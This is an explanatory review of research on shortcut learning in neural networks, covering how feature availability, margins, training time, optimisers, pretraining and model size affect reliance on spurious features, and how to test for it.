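Two features can be equally reliable but not equally easy for a network to pick up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied these two properties separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They call the first predictivity, which is how well a feature alone predicts the label in the training data, and the second availability, which is how easily a given network can extract the feature from the input.

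Each of their artificial examples starts from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and moving its averages for the two classes further apart makes the feature more predictive. The core feature had a predictivity of 90% throughout. They then multiplied each number by a chosen factor and added it to a 100-number input along its own random direction. Multiplying the shortcut by 64 makes it take up much more of the input without making it more reliable. In other experiments, they made the core feature less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions, which the network had to undo.

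After training, they fed the network an evenly spaced grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers and recorded its decisions. The reliance score is +1 if the decisions always follow the shortcut, −1 if they always follow the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. Some reliance is justified if the shortcut is informative. With the correlation of 0.6 between the two numbers within each class, the best classifier gives a shortcut with 85% predictivity about 40% as much weight as the core feature, and gives one with about 78% predictivity no weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the best classifier's reliance from the network's and call the difference shortcut bias.

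When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues plot one network with a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in linear networks, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, was enough to produce it.

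The size of an object in a picture has a similar effect. In one experiment, the colour of a circle encoded the shortcut and the colour of a square encoded the core feature. A ResNet18 network relied more on the circle when the circle covered more pixels than the square. At a ratio of four to one, it did so even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

If a feature becomes ten times larger, a linear model can compute the same output by reducing that feature's weight to a tenth. To explain why ReLU networks differ, Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, this kernel stays nearly constant during training, and the network's predictions are a sum of fixed patterns called eigenfunctions. The linear kernel in their analysis has only one relevant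 eigenfunction, so rescaling a feature can change the size of the prediction but not its shape. The ReLU kernel has two, one straight and one curved, and their mixture depends on the scale of each feature. If two features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the larger one.

The calculation assumes an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and very little variation within each class, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation. The difference between the two features also appears only in the ninth derivative of its measure, so the result indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

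Hermann and colleagues also tested availability on Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much more than it would for the best classifier. Accuracy on these pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. These changes didn't affect how well the background predicted the label in training, so predictivity can't explain the improvement.

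### A linear model that memorises the exceptions

Puli and colleagues show that even a linear model can rely on a redundant shortcut. Write the label y as +1 or −1. Each input has 300 numbers:

x = (10·z, y, 298 numbers of random noise)

The second number is the label y itself, so the core feature predicts the label perfectly. The shortcut z equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. It is multiplied by 10, which makes it more available than the core feature. The noise numbers have mean 0 and variance 1 and are unrelated to the label.

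The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples with the usual log loss. It reached 100% accuracy in training, with a loss of around one billionth. They then tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy was below 40%. It was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% accurate on the rest. From these two figures, we can calculate that the shortcut contributed more than twice as much to the model's score as the perfect feature did.

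The margin of an example is its label times the model's score. It is positive when the model is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The log loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), never reaches zero, so training continues to increase the margins even after the model classifies every training example correctly. Earlier theoretical work showed that the weights of a linear model then approach the direction of the *maximum-margin* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all solutions that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

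A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so the sum of its squared weights is 1. A weight of 0.3 on the shortcut adds only 0.09 to that sum and already contributes 3 to the score. On the exceptions, however, it contributes −3, which the rest of the score has to offset.

The noise can do this because it identifies each example. If the model adds a scaled copy of one example's noise to its weights on the noise, that example's score changes by about 298 times the scale. For any other example, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the score typically changes by about √298, or 17, times the scale. The model can therefore correct one exception without changing the other examples' scores much.

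Suppose only five of the 1,000 examples are exceptions. With a weight of 0.3 on the shortcut and none on the core feature, the noise must add 4 to the margin of each exception to bring it from −3 to 1. The noise weights that achieve this have a sum of squares of about 0.27, and the shortcut weight adds 0.09, for a total of 0.36, well below 1. The other 995 examples have margins of 3, give or take about 0.5, and even the lowest of these will usually be above 1. So the maximum-margin solution can't use only the core feature. With 100 exceptions, as in the actual experiment, memorising them adds more to the sum of squares, and the trained model gives the core feature some weight too.

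Puli and colleagues prove more generally that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the input has enough noise dimensions relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. The noise memorised from the training exceptions doesn't help with a new exception, which has different noise, so the model is wrong on most such examples.

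Many explanations attribute shortcut learning to overparameterisation, which means having more adjustable weights than training examples. This model has 300 weights and 1,000 examples, so it couldn't memorise arbitrary labels for all of them. But it only needs to memorise the exceptions, because the shortcut predicts the other labels correctly.

### What happens when large margins are penalised

In the case with five exceptions, most examples have a margin of about 3 and the exceptions have a margin of 1. A solution that used only the core feature would give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their data, only such a solution does this, as long as there are more examples than weights. Equal margins require 300 weights to satisfy 1,000 equations, and the noise makes that impossible unless the solution uses only the core feature.

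They therefore tried four loss functions that stop rewarding confidence above some level. The simplest adds a penalty proportional to the square of the score. With this penalty, an example's loss falls until its margin reaches a certain value and then rises, which pushes all the margins towards that value. Other researchers had already proposed this penalty, called spectral decoupling, for a different theoretical reason.

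Puli and colleagues compared these losses with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups are a shortcut for "toxic". They measured the accuracy on the worst combination of label and shortcut:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| With penalty on the squared score | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
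| Ordinary loss, tuned without shortcut labels | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| With penalty, tuned without shortcut labels | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

In the first two rows, the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using validation data that recorded the shortcut, while in the last two they had only the class labels. The penalty improved the result by 7 to 13 percentage points, although each figure is an average of only two training runs.

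These improvements are consistent with the margin explanation but don't establish it for large networks. The networks in these tests have more weights than training examples, so many solutions can give equal margins, and some may use the shortcut. The proof that equal margins imply reliance on the core feature doesn't apply to these networks.

### Which feature does the network learn first?

The maximum-margin argument concerns the end of training, and several papers from 2026 cover how the model gets there. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) identify features with the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel. With squared error as the loss, the part of the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time and η is the learning rate. A feature with ten times the eigenvalue therefore takes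 a tenth of the time to learn.

They work out the eigenvalues for a linear network on data that form clusters. Imagine that 95% of the examples lie in two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, one for each class, along a shortcut direction. The other 5% lie in two clusters along a direction at right angles to it. Every cluster's centre is at distance 1 from the origin, and the examples in each cluster vary around the centre with variance v in every direction. The eigenvalues are then 0.95 + v for the shortcut direction and 0.05 + v for the other. Lim and colleagues also derive the weights that the network has after training, which are 0.95/(0.95 + v) and 0.05/(0.05 + v):

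| Variance v | Speed of shortcut relative to other direction | Final weight on shortcut | Final weight on other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 times | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 7 times | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times | 0.66 | 0.09 |

When there is no variation inside the clusters, the network learns the shortcut much faster but ends up weighting the two directions equally. As the variation grows, the difference in learning speed shrinks and the final weights favor the shortcut more. Even in this simple case, then, learning a feature first and relying on it most are separate effects.

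Lim and colleagues use this result to argue that large margins are not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They show that if the penalty on the squared score becomes very strong, the log-loss solution points in the same direction as the squared-error solution, which still favours the shortcut whenever the examples vary within their clusters.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about equal margins, because the data differ. In the data of Puli and colleagues, one input number equals the label exactly, and training with squared error would recover it. The clusters contain no such number, so a linear model can only approximate their labels. The shortcut direction improves that approximation, so the shortcut is informative for that model. The penalty seems to help with a redundant shortcut, but it can't remove the incentive to use an informative one.

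Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the shortcut to come first. They use a spiked covariance model, in which the input consists of random noise plus a few strong directions that carry the features. Let α be the share of training examples in which shortcut and label agree, and let βₛ and β꜀ be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. The network learns the shortcut faster at the start if

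βₛ · (2α − 1) > β꜀

In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the background must be at least 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If the background and label agreed in only 75% of the examples, the background would have to be at least twice as strong as the bird.

The proof again assumes a very wide network with a nearly constant kernel, and it covers only an initial period of training. During that period, the average network has a positive margin on examples that fit the shortcut and a negative margin on exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi do not strictly define "strength", so nobody can use the condition to predict what will happen on a new dataset. They did find the expected order when they trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

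Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, likewise prove that a network first learns the features that explain more of the variance. But these features don't have to stay dominant. On coloured MNIST digits, their network learned the colour quickly, but the digit became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. This fits both the memorised fingerprints and the effect of variation within clusters. Their theory of the later stages, in which batch size affects the outcome, assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.

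Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, study networks with small starting weights on data that a linear boundary cannot separate. Early in training, the hidden units that matter cluster around a few directions, however many units the network has. For one kind of data, in which the label depends on a combination of two inputs, the simplicity bias grows stronger as the loss approaches zero. This result relies on an assumption about a network with four hidden units, which they checked by experiment but did not prove.

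### Do these explanations conflict?

They agree that predictivity alone doesn't determine which features a network uses. They also fit an explanation of why a network that learns the shortcut first can keep relying on it. Under log loss, an example with a margin of 5 has only about 1% as much influence on the weights as it had at the start, when its margin was 0. Once the shortcut has produced large margins on most examples, these hardly push the network to learn anything else. The remaining examples still do, but if there are only a few, the network can memorise them.

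Puli and colleagues object that if simplicity bias means a preference for straight boundaries over curved ones, it can't explain their result, because both of their features need only one straight boundary. They also argue that simplicity bias describes early training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. The first objection seems right, though it applies less to definitions based on signal size. The second is less convincing, because the networks that ignored the vehicles had finished training, and the theorem by Morwani and colleagues is about the network that training converges to.

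Two papers on shortcuts seem to contradict each other about margins because they measure them differently. Shah and colleagues argue that simplicity bias leads to small margins, whereas Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to a preference for large ones. Shah and colleagues measure how far an input must move to change the network's answer, and using several features at once would increase that distance. Puli and colleagues measure the score relative to the size of the weights. The two measures are equivalent for a linear model but can be very different for a network with hidden layers. In the setting that Morwani and colleagues analyse, the network with the largest margin relative to its weights uses only the single-cut feature.

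The results on linear models also look inconsistent. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in them, whereas Puli and colleagues found a lot, probably because of the noise in their data. Hermann and colleagues used inputs that contain only the two features, and their networks minimise squared error, so rescaling a feature does not change the best linear solution. Puli and colleagues added 298 noise dimensions and used log loss, so their model could use less total weight by memorising the examples where the shortcut fails. Availability can therefore matter in a linear model if handling those examples takes little weight.

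Nearly all of this evidence comes from constructed data, including Waterbirds. The researchers had to know how predictive each feature was and change one while keeping the other fixed, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs. The experiments show that each mechanism can produce shortcut learning, but not how much each contributes in a system such as a chest X-ray classifier.

The tests on natural images are harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues found that a "shortcut label" was more available than the true one in a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA. But they had chosen that label by hand to resemble the network's predictions, so the finding partly reflects that choice. Hermann and colleagues used CelebA to train networks to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", treating a smile as the irrelevant feature. The networks relied on the smile more than its predictivity justified.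 But the people who labelled the photographs may have found smiling faces more attractive, in which case the smile was not irrelevant to the label.

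## Do more data, longer training or a different optimiser remove the shortcut?

A network that learns the shortcut first may still stop relying on it later. Most shortcuts fail on some training examples. A larger dataset contains more of these exceptions, and longer training gives the network more time to learn from them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many examples a network needs before it switches from an easy feature to a more accurate one. The paper's reasoning also implies that a network trained on too much data may stop relying on the core feature.

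### Counting bits

The theory treats learning as compression. Imagine that two people have the same X-rays, but only one of them knows the diagnoses and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a model and then use its predictions to shorten the list of diagnoses. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If a model is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 90%, a label takes 0.15 bits when the model is right and 3.32 when it is wrong, or 0.469 on average. For N examples, the whole message has the length

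total = bits for the model + N × average bits per label

A two-part code describes the model, then the data given that model. According to the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total length. The length of the first part doesn't depend on the dataset size N, while the length of the second grows with N, so accuracy matters more relative to simplicity as the dataset grows.

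Suppose a shortcut model takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a core model takes 1,000 bits and is right 98% of the time, which brings its labels down to 0.141 bits each:

| Training examples | Total with shortcut model | Total with core model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 147 bits | 1,014 bits |
| 1,000 | 569 bits | 1,141 bits |
| 2,750 | 1,390 bits | 1,389 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,790 bits | 2,414 bits |

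The core model has the smaller total above about 2,750 examples. If the shortcut is right 97% of the time, encoding each label with it takes only 0.194 bits, and the crossover moves to about 17,000 examples. The data then contain about 510 exceptions to the shortcut, compared with 275 in the first case, so the number of exceptions needed changes much less than the number of examples. If the shortcut is right 98% of the time, as the core model is, the core model never has the smaller total, however large the dataset.

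In an ideal code, the shortcut model gains almost nothing by memorising its exceptions. Specifying which 100 of 1,000 examples are exceptions takes about 464 bits, nearly as many as the 469 bits needed to encode the labels without memorising them. But ordinary training doesn't minimise the number of bits, and the linear classifier with 300 input numbers memorised its exceptions because doing so took little total weight. It therefore isn't obvious that networks behave like ideal compressors, so Marty and colleagues had to test whether they do.

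### When a larger dataset makes the model less robust

In the example above, the core model is the most accurate one. If the environment also helps predict the label, a model that recognises the environment can be more accurate, just as the best predictor uses clues to a hidden confounder. Take the two sites where 90% and 10% of patients are ill and the core sign matches the true condition 80% of the time. A model that uses only the core sign needs 0.722 bits to encode each label, and one that also uses the site needs 0.364. Suppose the images have no metal token and the only clue to the site is a faint noise pattern from the scanner. If the core-sign model takes 1,000 bits to describe and a model that also recognises the scanner takes 10,000, the second gives the smaller total for model and labels above about 25,000 images.

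The model doesn't need to be given the hospital's name, because it can infer the hospital from faint clues in the image. But learning to read those clues takes extra bits, which are justified only if there are enough images. A developer who collects more scans from the same two hospitals could therefore end up with a model that relies more on the hospital.

There are thus two thresholds for the amount of data. Above the lower one, the core feature gives a smaller total than the simple shortcut. Above the upper one, recognising the environment as well makes the total smaller still. Marty and colleagues call the range between them a robustness window, but it doesn't always exist. If the images contain the metal token, a model that reads only the token might take 100 bits and would need 0.469 bits per label. That model would be simpler and more accurate than the core-sign model, so no amount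 of data from these sites would favour the core sign alone. More varied environments can reduce the lower threshold by making the shortcut less predictive.

### A test with coloured digits and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits it takes to describe a trained network. They trained networks on growing amounts of data and measured each one's loss on the next batch of examples. The sum of the earlier networks' excess losses, compared with the final network, estimates the final network's description length. For example, if the loss were 1 bit higher on each of the first 300 examples and no higher after that, the description length would be 300 bits. To estimate the number of bits needed for a single feature, they randomly shuffled all the others.

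By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The theory uses how quickly the network learns each feature separately to predict what happens when features compete. It doesn't explain why a network learns colour more easily than shape.

The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one environment, low digits were green and high digits were red, and the colours were reversed in the other. In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit always predicted it. Small networks relied mainly on colour when trained on few images, but relied on the digit when trained on more.

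In the second experiment, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using only the digit could reach at most 85% accuracy. They also put a watermark in the last column of pixels, using a different set of 50 patterns for each environment. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then predict the label exactly from the colour. (The environment isn't strictly a confounder here, because it changes how colour relates to the label but doesn't influence the label itself.) Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and fell at larger ones as the networks learned to use the watermarks.

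Marty and colleagues measured the networks' reliance on a feature by shuffling it among the test images and recording how far accuracy dropped. The observed crossover is the dataset size at which the drop for one feature overtakes the drop for the other. They then varied the noise in the colours and labels and the number of watermark patterns. Noisier colours made the networks switch to the digit sooner, noisier labels made them switch away from it sooner, and more watermark patterns delayed the switch away from the digit. The predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976.

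The prediction is less accurate about how the switch happens. The theory compares models that use entirely separate features, so it predicts a sudden change, but the networks shifted gradually and used both features for a while. Marty and colleagues expect this to happen more in real tasks, where many features are partly predictive. They also tested only networks with two hidden layers on small images, because measuring description length requires training a network from scratch at every dataset size. Nobody can yet calculate the two thresholds for a chest X-ray model, so a hospital can't use the theory to decide how many scans to collect.

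### Longer training

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, varied both the strength of the confounding and the length of training. Their networks predict a sound from a description of a video. The sound depends on the event, such as a cup hitting the floor, and not on what the objects look like. In the simplest version, there are eight events and eight appearances, and the video is a list of 32 numbers in which the appearance is easier to read than the event. During training, the appearance matched the event with a chosen probability and was otherwise random. In the test, it was always random. The table shows the mean squared error in the test, multiplied by 1,000:

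| Probability that appearance was set to match the event | 400 steps | 1,500 steps | 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 51.9 | 21.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.00 | 104.6 | 113.1 | 132.0 |

The error on familiar data was about 0.001, or 1 in the table's units. When the probability was 0.99, the networks relied heavily on appearance after 400 steps but hardly at all by 6,000. When confounding was perfect, longer training increased the error. Xu and colleagues prove that in this case a rule based on appearance and a rule based on the event have the same training loss, so nothing in the data corrects the shortcut.

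The improvement in the other rows may not come from longer training alone. The researchers seem to have generated 256 new examples at each step. If so, at a probability of 0.99 the network had seen about 900 exceptions after 400 steps and 13,000 after 6,000. A developer with a fixed dataset shows the network the same exceptions repeatedly, and a large enough network can memorise them. So these results are better evidence for collecting more exceptions than for training longer on the ones available.

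Confounding can also be perfect for only some classes. In another experiment, four of the eight events always had their own appearance, while the other four had random ones. The test error was 0.0488 for the first four and 0.0012 for the others. Over the whole training set, appearance matched the event about 56% of the time, so a developer who checked only the overall figure could miss the confounding.

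Perfect confounding doesn't always lead to a shortcut. When Xu and colleagues raised the event's signal strength from 0.2 to 4, making it easier to read, the test error fell from 0.263 to 0.0027, even though appearance still matched the event in every training example. When two rules fit the training data equally well, which one the model learns can depend on how easy each feature is to read.

### SGD, Adam and Muon

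An optimiser uses the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to change the weights so that the loss falls. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and moves each weight in the opposite direction, in proportion to the gradient. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so weights with small gradients can move about as fast as those with large ones. Muon, a newer optimiser popular for training language models, rescales the update for a whole matrix of weights at once so that it is about equally strong in every direction.

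Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain how the choice of optimiser could affect shortcuts. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then the weaker ones, each in a time inversely proportional to its strength. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes about four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while simplified Muon learns the weaker one in half the time. SGD should therefore do worse than Muon when the shortcut is the stronger pattern, and better when the core feature is.

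Most earlier evidence was about strong shortcuts. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish zeros from ones and twos, with a red patch in the corner of every zero and a green patch on the other digits. After they swapped the patch colours, the network trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate and the one trained with Adam was 86% accurate. Networks trained with Adam were also more accurate on the worst group in Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

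Switching from SGD to Adam can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut but leave most of it in place. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits above vehicles, in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always did. On the worst combination of digit and vehicle, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. The earlier layers of both networks had therefore learned a good deal about the vehicles, and more with Adam.

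Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite ranking with a weaker shortcut. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that indicated which digit it was, then tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. At the pixel's default brightness, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Adam also did worse than SGD. As the pixel got brighter, the ranking reversed and Muon relied on it less than SGD did. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

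Dragutinović and colleagues compare brightness levels using the best accuracy each network reached at any point in training. To stop training at that point, a developer would need test images that lack the shortcut or contradict it. All these experiments were also small, and they draw no conclusion about Muon in large language models.

The ranking of optimisers can also depend on inputs that have nothing to do with the label or the shortcut. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, built a task in which the label depends on one of three pairs of features. The pairs apply to 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples, and the data also contain a misleading cue and a large number of irrelevant background inputs. In a second version, the researchers froze the first-layer weights attached to the background at their random starting values. The background still entered the network,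 but the network could no longer adapt those weights to it. Accuracy on the rarest pair was as follows:

| | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

Muon's 12-point advantage disappeared, and freezing the weights helped every optimiser more than switching to Muon had helped SGD. On another task, which had irrelevant inputs but no shortcut, 20 optimiser configurations all stayed at about 50% on the hardest examples. Freezing the weights on the irrelevant inputs raised this to about 70% for the three main optimisers, but removing those inputs after training didn't help. These results fit the idea that networks use noise to memorise examples they would otherwise have to learn a rule for. However, freezing requires a list of the irrelevant inputs, which nobody has for photographs.

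The optimiser's settings may also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links higher learning rates to less reliance on shortcuts.

### Pretraining

Many developers start from a network already trained on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own task. Marty and colleagues suggest that this makes complex features easier to learn. If the network already recognises animal shapes, the task needs fewer additional bits, and the first threshold falls.

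Experiments conflict on whether pretraining reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures where the animal's colour was correlated with the class. The network relied more on colour when it started from random weights, and more on the animal when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) conclude that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to unfamiliar kinds of input but, as a rule of thumb, doesn't correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

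Xu and colleagues also found that pretraining wasn't enough. They kept an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 fixed and trained a small network on its output to produce a different tone for each handwritten digit. In training, each digit had its own colour. When the test colours were random, the share of correct tones fell from 100% to 16% (chance was 10%). The ResNet's output still carried information about the digit's shape, since the same setup reached 93% when training also penalised changes in the small network's output after recolouring.

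The difference may arise because ImageNet contains labelled cats and dogs, so pretraining had already taught the network to distinguish them, but contains no labelled handwritten digits. The digits were also perfectly confounded with colour. If so, pretraining may help when it makes the core feature more available than the shortcut, and do little when it makes both available. No experiment here directly varies how available each feature is. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the bias can give a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset with it. This suggests that a pretrained network often has the right features and needs examples that favour them.

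### Model size

Making the network larger doesn't add information that is missing from the data. Xu and colleagues increased their sound predictor from 2,700 to 1.1 million weights under perfect confounding, and its error with random appearances stayed about the same, at 0.173 for the smallest network and 0.184 for the largest. Perfect confounding is the hardest case for a larger network because the data contain no exceptions to learn from, so this result is only weak evidence about whether size helps when there are some.

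*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three Tülu 3 language models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, that were fine-tuned on the same examples. All three picked up accidental patterns from those examples. For instance, they gave shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, and left out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

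*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes analyses from 2023 in which larger models did worse because their extra capacity went into imitating undesirable patterns or following misleading signals. The tests came from a competition that looked for tasks on which larger models do worse, so they can't show how common this is. Large pretrained models still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 image question-answering models on 124 misleading correlations, and even the best models of the time often relied on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples made the models more accurate on correlations they had not seen, but lowered their overall performance.

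## How can one tell whether a model uses the intended concept or a shortcut?

Accuracy on ordinary test data can't show whether a model uses the intended concept or a shortcut, because the confounder is present there too and the shortcut still works. Such a test can even favour a model that relies on the shortcut. In the cat-and-dog experiment by Clark and colleagues, networks trained without watermarks scored 0.85 on pictures with the 80/20 pattern, while networks trained on that pattern scored 0.92. On the half-and-half pictures, the networks trained without watermarks did better, scoring 0.87 against 0.79. To tell such models apart, a developer needs test cases where the shortcut and the intended concept lead to different predictions.

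### Accuracy by group

Take the two sites again, where the marker matches the true condition 90% of the time and the core sign 80%. Splitting the patients by condition and marker gives four groups:

| True condition | Marker | Share of patients | Follow the marker | Follow the core sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Site 1 | 45% | 100% | 80% |
| Healthy | Site 0 | 45% | 100% | 80% |
| Healthy | Site 1 | 5% | 0% | 80% |
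| Ill | Site 0 | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| All patients | | 100% | 90% | 80% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. It is 0% for the marker rule and 80% for the core rule, although the marker rule has higher average accuracy.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be large. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained the language model BERT to recognise toxic comments in CivilComments. They formed 16 groups by pairing each of the two labels with each of eight identities that a comment might mention, such as "black" or "Muslim". Average accuracy was 92.6%, but worst-group accuracy was 59.0%.

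Measuring accuracy by group requires a record of the suspected shortcut for every test example, and the most informative groups are often small. If a model is right 80% of the time in a group of 20 patients, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The lowest of 16 such figures also tends to underestimate the model's true accuracy in that group. A low figure can also have a cause other than the shortcut. For example, the ill patients at site 0 may have milder infections, which are harder to see. Low worst-group accuracy is a good warning sign, but finding out what the model relies on takes further tests.

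### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test is to train a second model on only the suspected confounder, such as the hospital's name. In the two-site example, this baseline is right 90% of the time, so a shortcut is available. The original model may not use it, though, because a model trained on the same data could have learned the core sign instead. A low baseline score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. In one of the coloured-digit experiments, colour alone did not predict the label, but it determined the label once the network could recognise the environment.

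The next test measures performance within each level of the confounder, here within each site. Plain accuracy is misleading for this, because the marker rule is right 90% of the time at each site by giving every patient there the same answer. AUROC is more useful, since it measures whether the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones:

| AUROC | Marker only | Marker and core sign | Core sign only |
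|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites together | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Within one site | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New source, site and disease unrelated | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Within a site, the marker-only model does no better than guessing, while the model that uses both the marker and the core sign does as well as the core-sign model. A good within-site result therefore shows that a model has learned something besides the site, but the model may still use the site as well. The test also requires overlap, meaning that each site must have both ill and healthy patients.

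The third row shows the third test, which uses data from an outside source. This test reveals the model that uses both features, even if the developer doesn't know what the shortcut is. However, performance can also drop because the new hospital has an older scanner, which would make the task harder for any model. If performance doesn't drop, the new hospital may have the same confounder.

The strongest test changes one feature and keeps the rest of the input fixed. Swapping the token reverses every answer from the marker rule but none from the core rule. For an image from site 1 without the core sign, the swap lowers the probability of disease from 69% to 3% in the model that uses both features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this test into a score. They add the suspected signal to images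 that lack it and that the model does not assign to the associated class, then measure the share that the model now assigns to that class. They call a model "spurious" if the share is above 85% and "normal" if it is below 10%. Shuffling a feature among the test examples, as in the experiments with digits and vehicles, is an easier version of the test.

If the edit changes nothing else, a different output proves that the model depends on the feature, but not that the dependence is a mistake. Suppose one input number is y + n and another is n, where n is noise unrelated to the label y. The best model subtracts the second number from the first to recover y, so it needs n even though n alone carries no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Clark and colleagues point out that a watermark lying over an animal could be one, because a model may need to recognise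 the watermark to correct for its effect on the image.

### Adding silence to fake speech

An edit can also accidentally damage the core feature, so Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, concentrated on the parts of a recording where nobody is speaking. They tested detectors of synthetic speech on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of real and fake recordings. How a recording is produced determines both whether it is fake and how much silence it contains, so the length of the silence predicts the label. Adding silence leaves the traces of speech synthesis intact.

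Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence to the start of the fake recordings and measured each detector's performance with a weighted error score, where lower is better. For a detector trained with ordinary audio distortions, the score rose from 0.004 to about 0.26, so it clearly relied on silence. For a detector whose training included randomly trimming the silence, the score rose from 0.203 to about 0.30. The researchers report relative increases of more than 60-fold for the first detector and about 50% for the second. These figures make the second look better than it is, because its score with the added silence was still slightly worse than the first's. When both real and fake recordings received the silence, the second detector did better, scoring about 0.18 against the first's 0.26.

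Removing all sound below 2 kHz from both classes made every detector perform worse. The researchers conclude that this edit removed genuine evidence of synthesis, so it can't show whether a detector uses a shortcut.

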